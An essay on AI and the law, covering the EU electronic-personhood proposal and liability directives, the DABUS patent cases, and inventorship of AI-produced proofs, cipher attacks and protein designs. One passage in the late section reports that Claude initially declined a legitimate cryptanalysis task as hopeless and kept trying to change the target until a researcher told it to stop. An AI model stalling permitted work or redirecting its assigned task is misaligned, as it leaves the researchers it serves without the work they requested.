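Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, opposed the idea from the start. In 2016, her study for the legal affairs committee, *European civil law rules in robotics*, advised Parliament against giving robots legal personality. In the spring of 2018, while the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI, she organised an open letter asking it to reject the proposal. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, among them computer scientists, law professors and company heads. By June, the letter had 257 signatories.

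The signatories disputed the premise that nobody could prove who was liable for a learning robot. They attributed this premise to an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed, told Delcker that the robot Sophia's appearances were dangerous for lawmakers, who are not engineers and have no reason to disbelieve what they see. Sophia received Saudi citizenship after the resolution, so that can't have influenced the vote. But by the spring of 2018 Sophia had also opened the Munich Security Conference and was part of the context in which the Commission had to decide.

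The letter also discussed three legal models for electronic persons. If robots were persons in the way humans are, they would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. If they were persons in the way companies are, they would need humans to represent and direct them. If the model were a trust, it would need a human trustee.

The human rights argument objected to something Parliament had not proposed. Delvaux replied that members had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse an option, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. James Hughes, a sociologist who expects some future robots to deserve rights, told Gizmodo that the argument was also circular because it amounted to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights.

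The comparison with companies is more damaging to the proposal. Delvaux assured critics that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. If so, a court could make that human pay without treating the robot as a legal person.

Others doubted that the EU had the power to act. At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries argued that the treaty article on the internal market, which Parliament had cited, would be a difficult basis for an entirely new civil law regime for robots. Zevenbergen et al. (2018) instead set out technological, economic, legal, moral and social conditions for AI personhood, and judged that these had not yet been met and seemed unlikely to be met soon.

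### A defendant without money

Joanna Bryson, who had criticised Sophia's citizenship, set out the most practical objection in 2017 with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, For, and By the People*. They accepted that a legislature could make robots legal persons but argued that it should not, because people would use robots to shield themselves from liability. If a robot did wrong on its own account, its victims would have a valid claim against something that had no assets to pay them with and that no court could meaningfully punish.

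Making a robot a separate legal person could weaken its manufacturer's incentive to prevent injuries and leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a robot has a one in a thousand chance of causing an injury that costs €3 million, and a better sensor would remove the risk for €2,000. The expected harm is €3,000 per robot, so a manufacturer that must pay for injuries has a reason to fit the sensor. Now suppose the robot is a legal person with a fund of €1 million, and the manufacturer owes nothing beyond that fund. The manufacturer's expected loss falls to €1,000, less than the price of the sensor, so it leaves the sensor out. If the injury happens, the victim is left €2 million short. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Companies create it too, and a firm could multiply it by making each risky robot a separate legal person with few assets, much as some businesses already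 split themselves into many small companies.

Sharkey called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility", and Delcker found that some manufacturers were pushing for the change. But the resolution was more careful than Sharkey suggested. Members insisted that, except in cases of property damage, a future law must not limit how much a victim could recover merely because a machine had caused the harm. This safeguard protects the size of the claim, but a victim would still recover nothing if the fund meant to pay it were empty.

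Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have a legal personality like that of companies, because the existing model would stop working once robots were fully autonomous. Defenders answered that compulsory insurance could supply the assets, and that it might be financed by the wealth a robot accumulated over its "existence". Few robots of the time were likely to accumulate any, since a factory robot's earnings belong to the factory. Having the owner or manufacturer pay the premiums is more realistic.

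That would solve the victim's problem if the cover were large enough, as a €3 million policy would be in the example. If the insurer charges about €3,000 for a robot without the sensor and almost nothing for one with it, the manufacturer again has a reason to fit the sensor. This depends on whether insurers can judge the risk, which is hard with a new technology, but it would be just as hard whoever held the policy.

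So the objection that a robot would have no money to pay damages doesn't defeat a well-insured electronic person. But insurance works equally well when the manufacturer or owner is insured, as car owners already are. Legal personality would still let the victim claim against the robot without working out which human was to blame. A register linking each robot to its insurer, with a right to claim from the insurer directly, would do that too.

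### How the idea lost its support

The Commission never took up the proposal for electronic persons. In the plenary debate before the vote, the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, welcomed the report as crucial and spoke about investment in robotics, according to The Parliament Magazine. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, opposed any legal status for robots because of moral hazard.

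The Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018, two weeks after the open letter. Its accompanying staff paper, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), described Parliament's resolution as a call for updated liability rules that took account of autonomous features in cars and robots. The Commission took up the liability problem but not Parliament's best-known solution, electronic personhood, and left the details to a group of outside experts.

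The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* in November 2019. It found that existing national rules gave victims at least basic protection, though complex, self-learning systems could make some claims too hard to bring. The group saw no need to give machines legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm. It also reasoned that an electronic person would need its own money before anyone could usefully sue it, that this fund would in effect cap liability, and that victims would then try to bring claims against the people behind it.

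The experts wanted strict liability for whoever controls and benefits from a risky system, such as a robot in a public space, rather than liability for the robot itself. If the user shares control with a company that runs the system's supporting software, the one with more control over the risk should be liable. Someone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the helper. Producers should remain liable for defects that appear after the sale as long as they control the updates, and should not be able to defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. If a system should have recorded its actions but the producer did not build in that ability, a court should presume whatever the missing record would have helped to prove.

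In the case of the delivery robot and the blind pedestrian, these proposals would make the operator pay, and nobody would have to show what the robot learned or when. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) criticised the report for treating very different technologies together and for ruling out electronic personhood so completely. They have a point that the experts were answering a question about compensation and that legal personhood can have other uses, such as holding property or making contracts, but compensation was the use Parliament had proposed.

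Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had prepared the text. Members declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, reasoning that harm from such systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with a limit of €2 million for death or injury. They also kept the 2017 idea of compulsory insurance for these operators, with a human or a company as the policyholder.

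### Liability for software instead

The Commission turned this work into two proposals in September 2022. One became the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

The directive settles the old doubt about whether software is a product by defining it as one, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.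 This is almost exactly the case that Parliament thought no existing rule could cover.

A manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing security update, within its control. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The legislators departed from the experts' advice by keeping the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, though member states may restrict it. Part of the old gap therefore remains for a learning system whose danger nobody could have known about at the time.

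The directive protects individuals against death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as the cost of a bad decision by an AI adviser, or discrimination by a hiring program. The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those claims. It kept the requirement of fault but would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims of such harm have to rely on contract law, other EU rules or national negligence law, and they still face the problem of proof that the working group began discussing in 2015.

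EU liability law was therefore late. The new rules start to apply more than ten years after Delvaux's draft, and companies sold software that could injure people throughout that time. Electronic personhood would not have helped injured people sooner, since it also needed legislation, insurers and a fund. The new directive does leave room for a fund, because member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where no liable company exists or the liable one is insolvent.

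## The DABUS patent applications

In patent law, the inventor is whoever devised the invention. Inventors often don't own the patents on their inventions, because most patents belong to companies. In October and November 2018, as support for electronic persons was fading in Brussels, the American AI developer Stephen Thaler filed two British patent applications for inventions he attributed to an AI system, DABUS. He asked patent offices to name DABUS as the inventor and to grant him the patents as the system's owner.

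Being named as an inventor would have given DABUS no property or duties. But unlike a robot's honorary citizenship, it presupposes that the machine can devise something new without a human doing the decisive part. Courts around the world have ruled on Thaler's request without testing whether DABUS could do this.

### A swarm of small networks

DABUS stands for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". It grew out of Thaler's earlier systems, called Creativity Machines, which combined two neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units). One network learned from existing examples, and random disturbances to its connections then made it produce variations on them. The other scored the results and steered the disturbances. Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, cites a 1996 toothbrush project in which such a system varied the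 number, grouping, angle and stiffness of the bristles. The company admits this problem was half solved in advance, since people already knew a toothbrush was bristles on a handle.

DABUS has many small networks instead of two. On the company's account and Thaler's, it works as follows:

1. Each network stores related memories, such as words, images or sounds. When the system detects several features at once, the networks that hold them link up.
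2. Random disturbances make and break links, so that new chains of networks form. Each chain represents a compound idea.
3. A chain sets off further networks, which hold memories of what usually follows. These represent the idea's consequences.
4. If the consequences include a "hot button", a network holding a memory of something important, the software strengthens or weakens the whole chain. Thaler compares this to the release of neurotransmitters in a brain. Other chains dissolve.
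5. Chains that the software has strengthened often enough become long-term memories, and a person can later question the system about them.

The company illustrates this with the toothbrush again, as a hypothetical example. If someone had given DABUS the task, it would have linked hog whiskers to a bamboo stalk, and the chain would have continued through scraping teeth, removing food and limiting bacteria to avoiding tooth decay.

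With many chains forming at once, the system needs a way to notice the new ones. Thaler (2015), in *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience*, describes filters that learn to reproduce familiar patterns. The filter takes in a pattern P_in and outputs its best reconstruction, P_out. The distance between them,

δ = |P_in − P_out|,

is small for a familiar pattern and large for a strange one. In Thaler's design, a camera can watch a screen that displays the state of the networks, and the filters pick out whatever has changed. A further component judges the merit of the change. If nothing good turns up, the system increases the random disturbances.

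The individual techniques are plausible. Noise does make a trained network produce variations, and engineers routinely use reconstruction error to detect unusual data. It is much less clear how a chain like "hog whiskers, bamboo stalk" becomes a workable product. Thaler's broader claims don't help his credibility. He says that DABUS has subjective feelings, by which he means chains of memories that a thought sets off. In 2019 Imagination Engines announced its patent on the system as arguably the successor to deep learning, which is still the method behind most modern AI.

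### The container and the beacon

The first invention is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges repeat at smaller and smaller sizes. The wall has the same thickness throughout, so a pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside. According to the application, *Food Container*, the bulges of one container fit into the pits of another, which would let shops sell several together without a plastic ring or sleeve. Squeezing the containers separates them. The rough surface should also be easier to grip and transfer heat faster. The wall could be made of metal, plastic, glass, pasta or liquorice.

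The second invention is an emergency light that flashes in an irregular rhythm. In the Artificial Inventor Project's *Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention* (2019), the application for this beacon, a computer makes a virtual coin toss every 300 milliseconds and moves a point one step up or down. The lamp flashes when the point crosses a set line. The software then measures how the flashes are spread out using

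D₀ = ln(N₀) / ln(N),

where N is the number of intervals and N₀ the number of crossings. It keeps sequences for which D₀, the fractal dimension, is near one half. That makes the number of flashes about the square root of the number of intervals. Thirty seconds contain 100 intervals, so the lamp would flash about ten times, in clusters with unpredictable gaps. The idea is that neither a brain nor a machine-vision system can get used to such a pattern and ignore it.

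The application asserts that human test subjects notice these flashes more easily, but it includes no test results. It also proposes using the lamp as a religious object in honour of a "cosmic consciousness", and attributes this idea to the neural networks.

### Who did the inventing

The beacon's main ideas came from Thaler's own publications. The application cites his papers from 1997 to 2017 for the theory that original ideas arise in the brain at about four hertz and with a fractal dimension of about one half. The beacon is a lamp that pulses with that rhythm. This doesn't prove that Thaler devised it, since human inventors also build on others' work. But if DABUS connected the theory to a lamp, it must have learned about an obscure theory held by its own developer.

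That is hard to reconcile with Thaler's account of the training. He told the British patent office that the machine had received only general training, according to the High Court's 2025 judgment in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Fordham IPLJ's *Patent Pending* (2020) reports his supporters' claim that DABUS worked from general data on various subjects. In an interview for IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship* (2023), Thaler went further, saying that there was "no training data per se", because the system absorbs patterns from its surroundings, and that nobody had given it prompts. Someone still chose those surroundings, and Thaler said the human role was to "occasionally correct system as would a parent".

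Thaler compared DABUS to a child to explain why he shouldn't be named as the inventor. Parents and teachers train a child, but nobody lists them on the child's patents. This is a fair answer to the claim that training alone makes someone an inventor, but parents don't usually search a child's memory for ideas and decide which to patent. Thaler said that people can question DABUS once it has accumulated discoveries, though doing so in ordinary language takes some expertise. He could not say when it had reached any particular idea.

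Somebody then had to recognise a chain of linked memories as a container worth patenting and describe it in words. One reader of the interview suggested that this might be the real moment of invention, because only then could anyone explain the idea to someone else. The published applications don't show how much of this work people did. They contain drawings, alternative materials and manufacturing limits, which a human drafter could easily have added, without separating these from whatever DABUS produced.

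An independent test would help show whether DABUS designed the products on its own. Outsiders could record everything the system had learned, let it run without correction and examine all its output, including the failures. No such test is publicly known, and nobody outside Thaler's company is known to have reproduced either invention. Thaler called DABUS "more of a proof-of-principle experiment conducted by just one person". A system built by one person that designed new products without even being given a goal would have been years ahead of the narrow AI systems of 2018.

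The British courts never examined what DABUS did. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court noted that the Comptroller, who heads the patent office, could not and did not investigate Thaler's factual assertions. The High Court confirmed in 2025 that the earlier proceedings had assumed those assertions were true. This was ordinary legal method, because if the law excludes machines as inventors, a judge can dismiss the case without finding out what the machine did.

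Australian judges were warier than British judges of taking Thaler at his word. Australia's appeal court pointed out that nobody had explored whether the application had a human inventor, and IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) contrasts the British willingness to accept his account with the approach of Australia's High Court.

Some authorities that rejected DABUS as an inventor also made claims about AI's abilities. A US district court said in 2021 that AI might one day be sophisticated enough to count as an inventor, but "that time has not yet arrived", as quoted by Conventus Law. Jeong's *"Still Premature" KIPO Declares AI Inventions and Patent Applications 'Invalid'* reports that South Korea's patent office took the same view in 2022. Both were probably right about DABUS, but neither had tested it.

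### Why a machine could not be the inventor

Thaler first tried to name DABUS. After that failed, he tried in several places to name himself instead. The main results are:

| Authority | Could DABUS be the inventor? | Could Thaler be the inventor instead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | Yes, 2021, without examination of the claim | Did not arise |
| Australia | Yes in 2021, no on appeal in 2022 | Not decided |
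| United States | No, 2022 | Not decided |
| United Kingdom | No, 2023 | No, 2025 |
| Germany | No, 2024 | Yes, 2024 |
| Switzerland | No, 2025 | Yes, 2025 |
| European Patent Office | No, 2021 | No, 2026 |

South Africa granted the first patent in July 2021. *In a world first, South Africa grants patent to an artificial intelligence* (Naidoo, 2021) reported a backlash from critics who argued that an AI system lacks the legal standing to be an inventor. The country's patent office does not examine whether an invention is new or non-obvious. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group of lawyers behind the applications, points out that the office does check formalities, including the inventor's name. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) answers that South Africa doesn't check claims about inventorship in international applications like this one, and that the press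 overrated the grant.

IPKat's reading is better. If the South African office had decided to accept machines as inventors, it would have had to explain how the patent passed from DABUS to Thaler, and it gave no such explanation with the grant. South Africa gave DABUS a status that presupposes an ability nobody had demonstrated, but it did so without considering whether a machine can be an inventor.

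A few days later, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia gave the only reasoned judgment in favour of a machine inventor. He read "inventor" as a word for whatever does the inventing, just as "dishwasher" can mean a person or an appliance. Nothing in the Australian statute expressly excluded machines, and he thought a broad reading would promote innovation. Thaler could own the patent because he owned and controlled the system that produced the invention.

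Five judges of the same court reversed this in April 2022. Under the Australian act, a patent can go to the inventor or to someone whose right comes from the inventor. The judges reasoned that this chain of ownership has to start with a person who can hold a right and pass it on, and DABUS could do neither. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

American judges reached the same result by interpreting the word "individual", which the US Patent Act uses to define an inventor. In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that the word ordinarily means a human being and that Congress had given no sign of meaning anything else. The act also uses "himself or herself" for inventors, never "itself". Thaler argued that patents on machine inventions would encourage innovation, but the court would not let a policy argument override clear text. The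 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023 and later declined to hear Thaler's separate claim to copyright in a machine-made image, according to Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*.

The UK Supreme Court, which gave the fullest answer on ownership, held unanimously in December 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person. Thaler also argued that he should own DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, the rule that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf.

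The judges replied that an invention is not a tangible thing like a calf, and that the Patents Act contains a complete list of the people who can obtain a patent. Owning the machine does not put someone on that list. The Artificial Inventor Project had also used examples that are not physical, such as the bitcoin that a computer earns for its owner. These examples weaken the argument about tangible things but not the one about the list, because patents exist only by statute, and the statute can determine who gets them.

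In the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), Lord Justice Birss agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor but would still have let the applications proceed. He saw the case as mainly about how the patent office should process forms. The law required Thaler to identify the person he believed to be the inventor. Thaler honestly believed there was no such person and had said so, which Birss considered enough. The other two judges disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with them.

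In 2019, the European Patent Office, which examines applications for 39 countries, refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Its Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusal in December 2021, ruling that an inventor must have legal capacity.

None of these rulings depended on what DABUS could do. Even if it had unquestionably invented the container on its own, the applications would have failed because it was not a natural person and could not transfer a right. The refusals therefore don't show that judges thought AI too weak to invent, and a more capable AI would be refused on the same grounds.

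### A human who caused the invention

In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected an application that named DABUS as the inventor and another that named no inventor. The judges held that a person can be the inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall result, even when an AI system found the technical solution. They treated the added words about DABUS as legally irrelevant but harmless.

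The court also doubted Thaler's premise, reasoning that, on current scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. If that is right, there will always be a person who can be named as the inventor.

This differs sharply from American law, under which the inventor is the person who formed a definite and complete idea of the invention in their mind. By Thaler's account, he did not know what DABUS would produce until he questioned it, so he could hardly have had the idea first. In Germany it was enough that he had set the process going. The Artificial Inventor Project summarises the German rule as requiring only that a human cause an invention to be made. This makes the rule sound somewhat more lenient than it is, because the court required a significant influence and did not settle how much a person must do. Someone who types one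 vague request into a system that another company built might not qualify.

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar decision in June 2025. It refused to let DABUS be named as the inventor but allowed the application to proceed with Thaler named instead. The court put more weight on the end of the process, reasoning that a person who recognises that an AI system has produced an invention, and files for a patent on it, can count as the inventor. The Swiss patent office did not appeal.

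Thaler tried the same solution in England and lost. He had filed a divisional application, which splits off part of an earlier application and keeps its filing date. Two days after the Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023, he submitted a new form naming himself as the inventor. He still stated in the form that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he had only trained DABUS.

In September 2025 the High Court called this statement "obviously defective". The patent office normally accepts a plausible claim of inventorship without investigating, but it doesn't have to accept one that the applicant contradicts on the same form. Thaler explained that the law had changed, but his beliefs had not. The court saw this as the problem, because applicants must state on the form what they believe. The Court of Appeal refused to hear a further appeal.

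IPKat reports that the judge sympathised with Thaler as a victim of his own honesty. Other applicants certainly name humans for inventions that AI systems produced, and nobody questions them. A commenter on IPKat's article proposed the neater solution that, once the Supreme Court had decided a machine cannot be an inventor, it should have followed that some human was, perhaps the builder, the operator or whoever interpreted the output. That is close to the German position.

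The European Patent Office seemed at first to leave this route open. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, the board remarked in its 2021 decision that the user or owner of an AI system could designate himself as the inventor. Thaler did so in a divisional application, the office refused it, and in February 2026 the board upheld the refusal. As a result, he can name himself as the inventor at the German patent office but not at the European Patent Office.

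### Eighteen jurisdictions

The number of places that Thaler has asked varies with the source. Jeong counted 16 countries in 2022, while Conventus Law wrote of more than a hundred, perhaps because one international application can lead to national applications in most of the world. The Artificial Inventor Project's own figure, in a summary last updated on 6 March 2026, is 18 jurisdictions. Its lists do add up to 18, if the European Patent Office counts as one:

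- three under "granted": South Africa, Germany and Switzerland
- five refusals under appeal: Brazil, Canada, China, New Zealand and South Korea
- eight final refusals: Australia, the European Patent Office, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States
- two pending: India and Singapore.

The campaign was less successful than the first group suggests. Only South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS. In Germany, Thaler obtained a utility model, a short-lived right that the office registers without checking whether the invention is new. His German patent application went back to the office for further examination after the 2024 ruling. In Switzerland, a court overturned a rejection but did not grant a patent. Saudi Arabia, which had announced Sophia's citizenship, first accepted the DABUS application's formalities, then rejected them.

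The Indian Patent Office (2026) refused the application on 15 April 2026, in the only known DABUS ruling since the project's update. The project had described the Indian case as awaiting initial examination, although the office had issued its first report in October 2021.

Much of the Indian order follows the foreign judgments. An inventor has to be able to hold rights, assign them and have a legal representative after death, and a machine can do none of this. Thaler's agent suggested at the hearing that the AI system could sign a proof of right if necessary. The official, Neeraj Kumar Meena, rejected this because a document signed by something without legal capacity transfers nothing. He correctly listed Germany among the countries that had rejected AI inventors, but did not mention that the German court had let Thaler be named as inventor instead.

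Meena found that the container, the only invention left in the Indian application, was obvious. An earlier German document already described cylindrical containers with curved surfaces that fit together, and other documents showed grooves, flanges and patterned walls. He reasoned that making the pattern fractal only changed the shape, and Thaler had supplied no measurements to show that a fractal wall worked better.

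By contrast, the Artificial Inventor Project says that both inventions passed a preliminary examination in Britain, where the patent office found them new, non-obvious and useful. Patent examiners often disagree, so the Indian finding isn't conclusive. But if it is right, the container was a routine variation on known packaging and not an invention, whoever devised it. The best-known example of machine inventing would then show little inventive ability, even if Thaler's account were entirely true.

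### The case for naming the machine

The Artificial Inventor Project argues that honesty about inventorship protects human inventors, because the title means less for those who earned it if people can also claim it for a machine's work. In the United States and Canada, a false statement about inventorship can also lead to criminal penalties. In The Economist's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, Thaler said that taking credit for DABUS's work would be criminal, and called the refusal to recognise machines "speciesism". The project's lawyers don't rely on the charge of speciesism, and accept that DABUS has no rights and that leaving its name off would not wrong it.

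Their other argument concerns incentives. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who leads the project, explained in IPWatchdog's *Professor Ryan Abbott on Why Patent Law Should Recognize AI Inventors* (2022) that the machine's owner would get the patent. People would then have a reason to build and use inventive machines. Patents also require publication, whereas a company that can't get one may keep a machine's discovery secret. The project adds the example of new medicines, where most of the cost comes from clinical trials rather than the initial discovery. A company that could not patent a molecule because a machine had found it might never pay for the trials.

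The medicines example is a strong argument for granting a patent, but not for naming the machine as the inventor. Germany's rule would let the company get its patent by naming a human. It is also unclear whether the machine's owner is the right person to reward. Wen Xie, who interviewed Thaler for IPWatchdog, described radiologists who had adapted BERT, Google's language model, to classify medical reports. If patents on machine inventions always went to the owner of the underlying model, Google could be rewarded for the radiologists' work. Thaler was the developer, user and owner of DABUS, so the courts never had to choose between those roles in his case.

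Xie was also wary of rewarding whoever writes the prompt, because a person could then get a patent with little skill and almost no risk. Her objection also applies to the German rule if courts read "significantly influenced" loosely.

The argument from honesty is harder to answer. The English ruling of 2025 depended on what Thaler had disclosed, and an applicant who had used the same machine without saying so would probably have succeeded. Such a rule encourages applicants to conceal a machine's role. But a patent office could require them to disclose what an AI system had contributed without naming the system as inventor. According to IPKat, British law contains no such requirement. The German form comes closest, because it names a person and records the machine's part, although the record has no legal effect.

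Courts have mostly said that any change is up to legislatures. The UK Supreme Court said it was not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable. Dawn reported that, according to Thaler's lawyers, the ruling showed British patent law to be "wholly unsuitable" for protecting such inventions. The US district court left the matter to Congress. In 2021, an Indian parliamentary committee recommended a separate category of rights for AI inventions, but Meena treated this as a policy proposal that had no effect until Parliament acted on it.

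This answer is a convincing reading of the statutes. A law that admitted machines as inventors would also have to specify who owns the results, what applicants must disclose and how to judge obviousness when a machine can try thousands of variations. A judge can't settle all of that in a case about one container.

The DABUS applications are not a fully satisfying way to settle how patent law should treat machines' inventions. In its first DABUS decision, in 2019, the British patent office acknowledged that the law predated machines like DABUS. It said it was legitimate to ask how the system should handle their inventions because "times have changed and technology has moved on", as quoted in Managing IP's *'DABUS'*. Abbott told Dezeen that year that a change would have been useful two decades earlier. US officials have since issued guidance that treats AI as a tool of human inventors, but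 it does not bind the courts, according to *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

The British government consulted the public on the matter and decided in June 2022 to leave patent law as it was. Most respondents thought that AI was not yet advanced enough to invent without human help. Unlike the courts' reasons, this one depends on what machines can do, so the government would have to reconsider it as machines improve.

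## Inventions and works made by newer AI under human-only rules

AI systems have improved a great deal since the British consultation of 2022. By the end of 2026 they had proved hundreds of theorems and found a serious weakness in a proposed security standard, while people did little more than set the task. Patent law still recognises only human inventors, and copyright law in most countries recognises only human authors.

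### Proofs, ciphers and proteins

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. People chose the problems, wrote the prompts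 and arranged publication, but did not guide the proof for most of the results.

Inventorship rules don't affect this work, because mathematics as such is not patentable, whether a person or a machine produced it. American courts treat a formula as an abstract idea, and the European Patent Convention does not count mathematical methods as inventions. A practical use of mathematics can qualify. For example, MIT obtained a patent on the RSA encryption method in 1983.

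Anthropic's work on cryptography is closer to something patentable. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

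Several AI agents worked on the problem together, reading the published research, running calculations and exchanging messages. Two of them investigated a hidden symmetry in the lattice, the regular grid of points on which HAWK's security depends. One judged the idea infeasible and gave up, but the other found a way to exploit the symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, though their keys would have to double in size to be as secure as before.

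One Anthropic researcher supervised the work. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and provided only what Anthropic calls project management, such as advice on tracking ideas and choosing software libraries.

In a companion project, Claude attacked a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first it would not work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. A researcher urged it on and suggested a harder version of the target. Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages, telling Claude to look for new attacks, stop trying to change the target, and ignore easy results. Claude eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to confirm that it was correct.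 The researcher's messages may well have been necessary, but they contained no cryptographic ideas.

OpenAI's protein research most resembles ordinary patent business, and the model had more help with it. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and designed much smaller proteins to bind to them. It worked by reasoning and writing code. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction.

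Onava, a protein company, tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough, since success depends heavily on the target. In OpenAI's experiment, 18 of the 35 successes were on a single target and only one was on the hardest (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*). In a later round, the models rewrote the binding parts of existing antibodies, and between 66% and 70% of those sequences still bound. This task is easier because the original antibodies already bind.

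GPT-6.2 supplied the shapes of the small proteins in the main experiment. A specialised program called SolubleMPNN then chose the amino-acid sequences, and two other programs selected which candidates to make. People picked the targets, set up this pipeline and ran the laboratory tests. They could specify in plain language where a protein should attach and how many coils or strands it should have. OpenAI published no figures on how tightly the proteins bind or how toxic they are, so none is close to being a medicine.

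### The American test of conception

By 2022, American courts had settled, in one of the DABUS cases, that only a human can be an inventor. The decision left open how much of the inventing the human has to do, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given examiners two different answers to that question.

The earlier one, USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), followed an executive order by President Biden. The office borrowed the test that courts use to decide whether each member of a human team is a joint inventor. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) lists the test's three "Pannu factors", named after a 1998 case. An inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must not be insignificant compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining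 what experts already know. A person working with AI had to pass this test for every claim, meaning each numbered statement that defines what the patent covers.

Under the 2024 guidance, a person did not become an inventor merely by posing a problem to an AI system or by building what the system had designed. Crowell & Moring's *Will the Real Inventor Please Stand Up* concluded that an examiner could not allow a patent on something an AI had conceived, even if a human had double-checked the claims.

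In November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the Pannu factors only determine which of several people are inventors. An AI system is not a person, so the factors don't apply when one human works alone with AI, and the only question is whether that human conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

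The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since the case law had stayed the same. They think the tone matters more than the wording, because the new director wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. But the new text, read literally, is stricter for someone who works alone with AI. Suppose a chemist works out half of a molecule and a model works out the rest. In 2024, the chemist's half could count as a significant contribution, which was enough. The 2025 text requires the chemist to have conceived the complete molecule, and no human partner conceived the other half.

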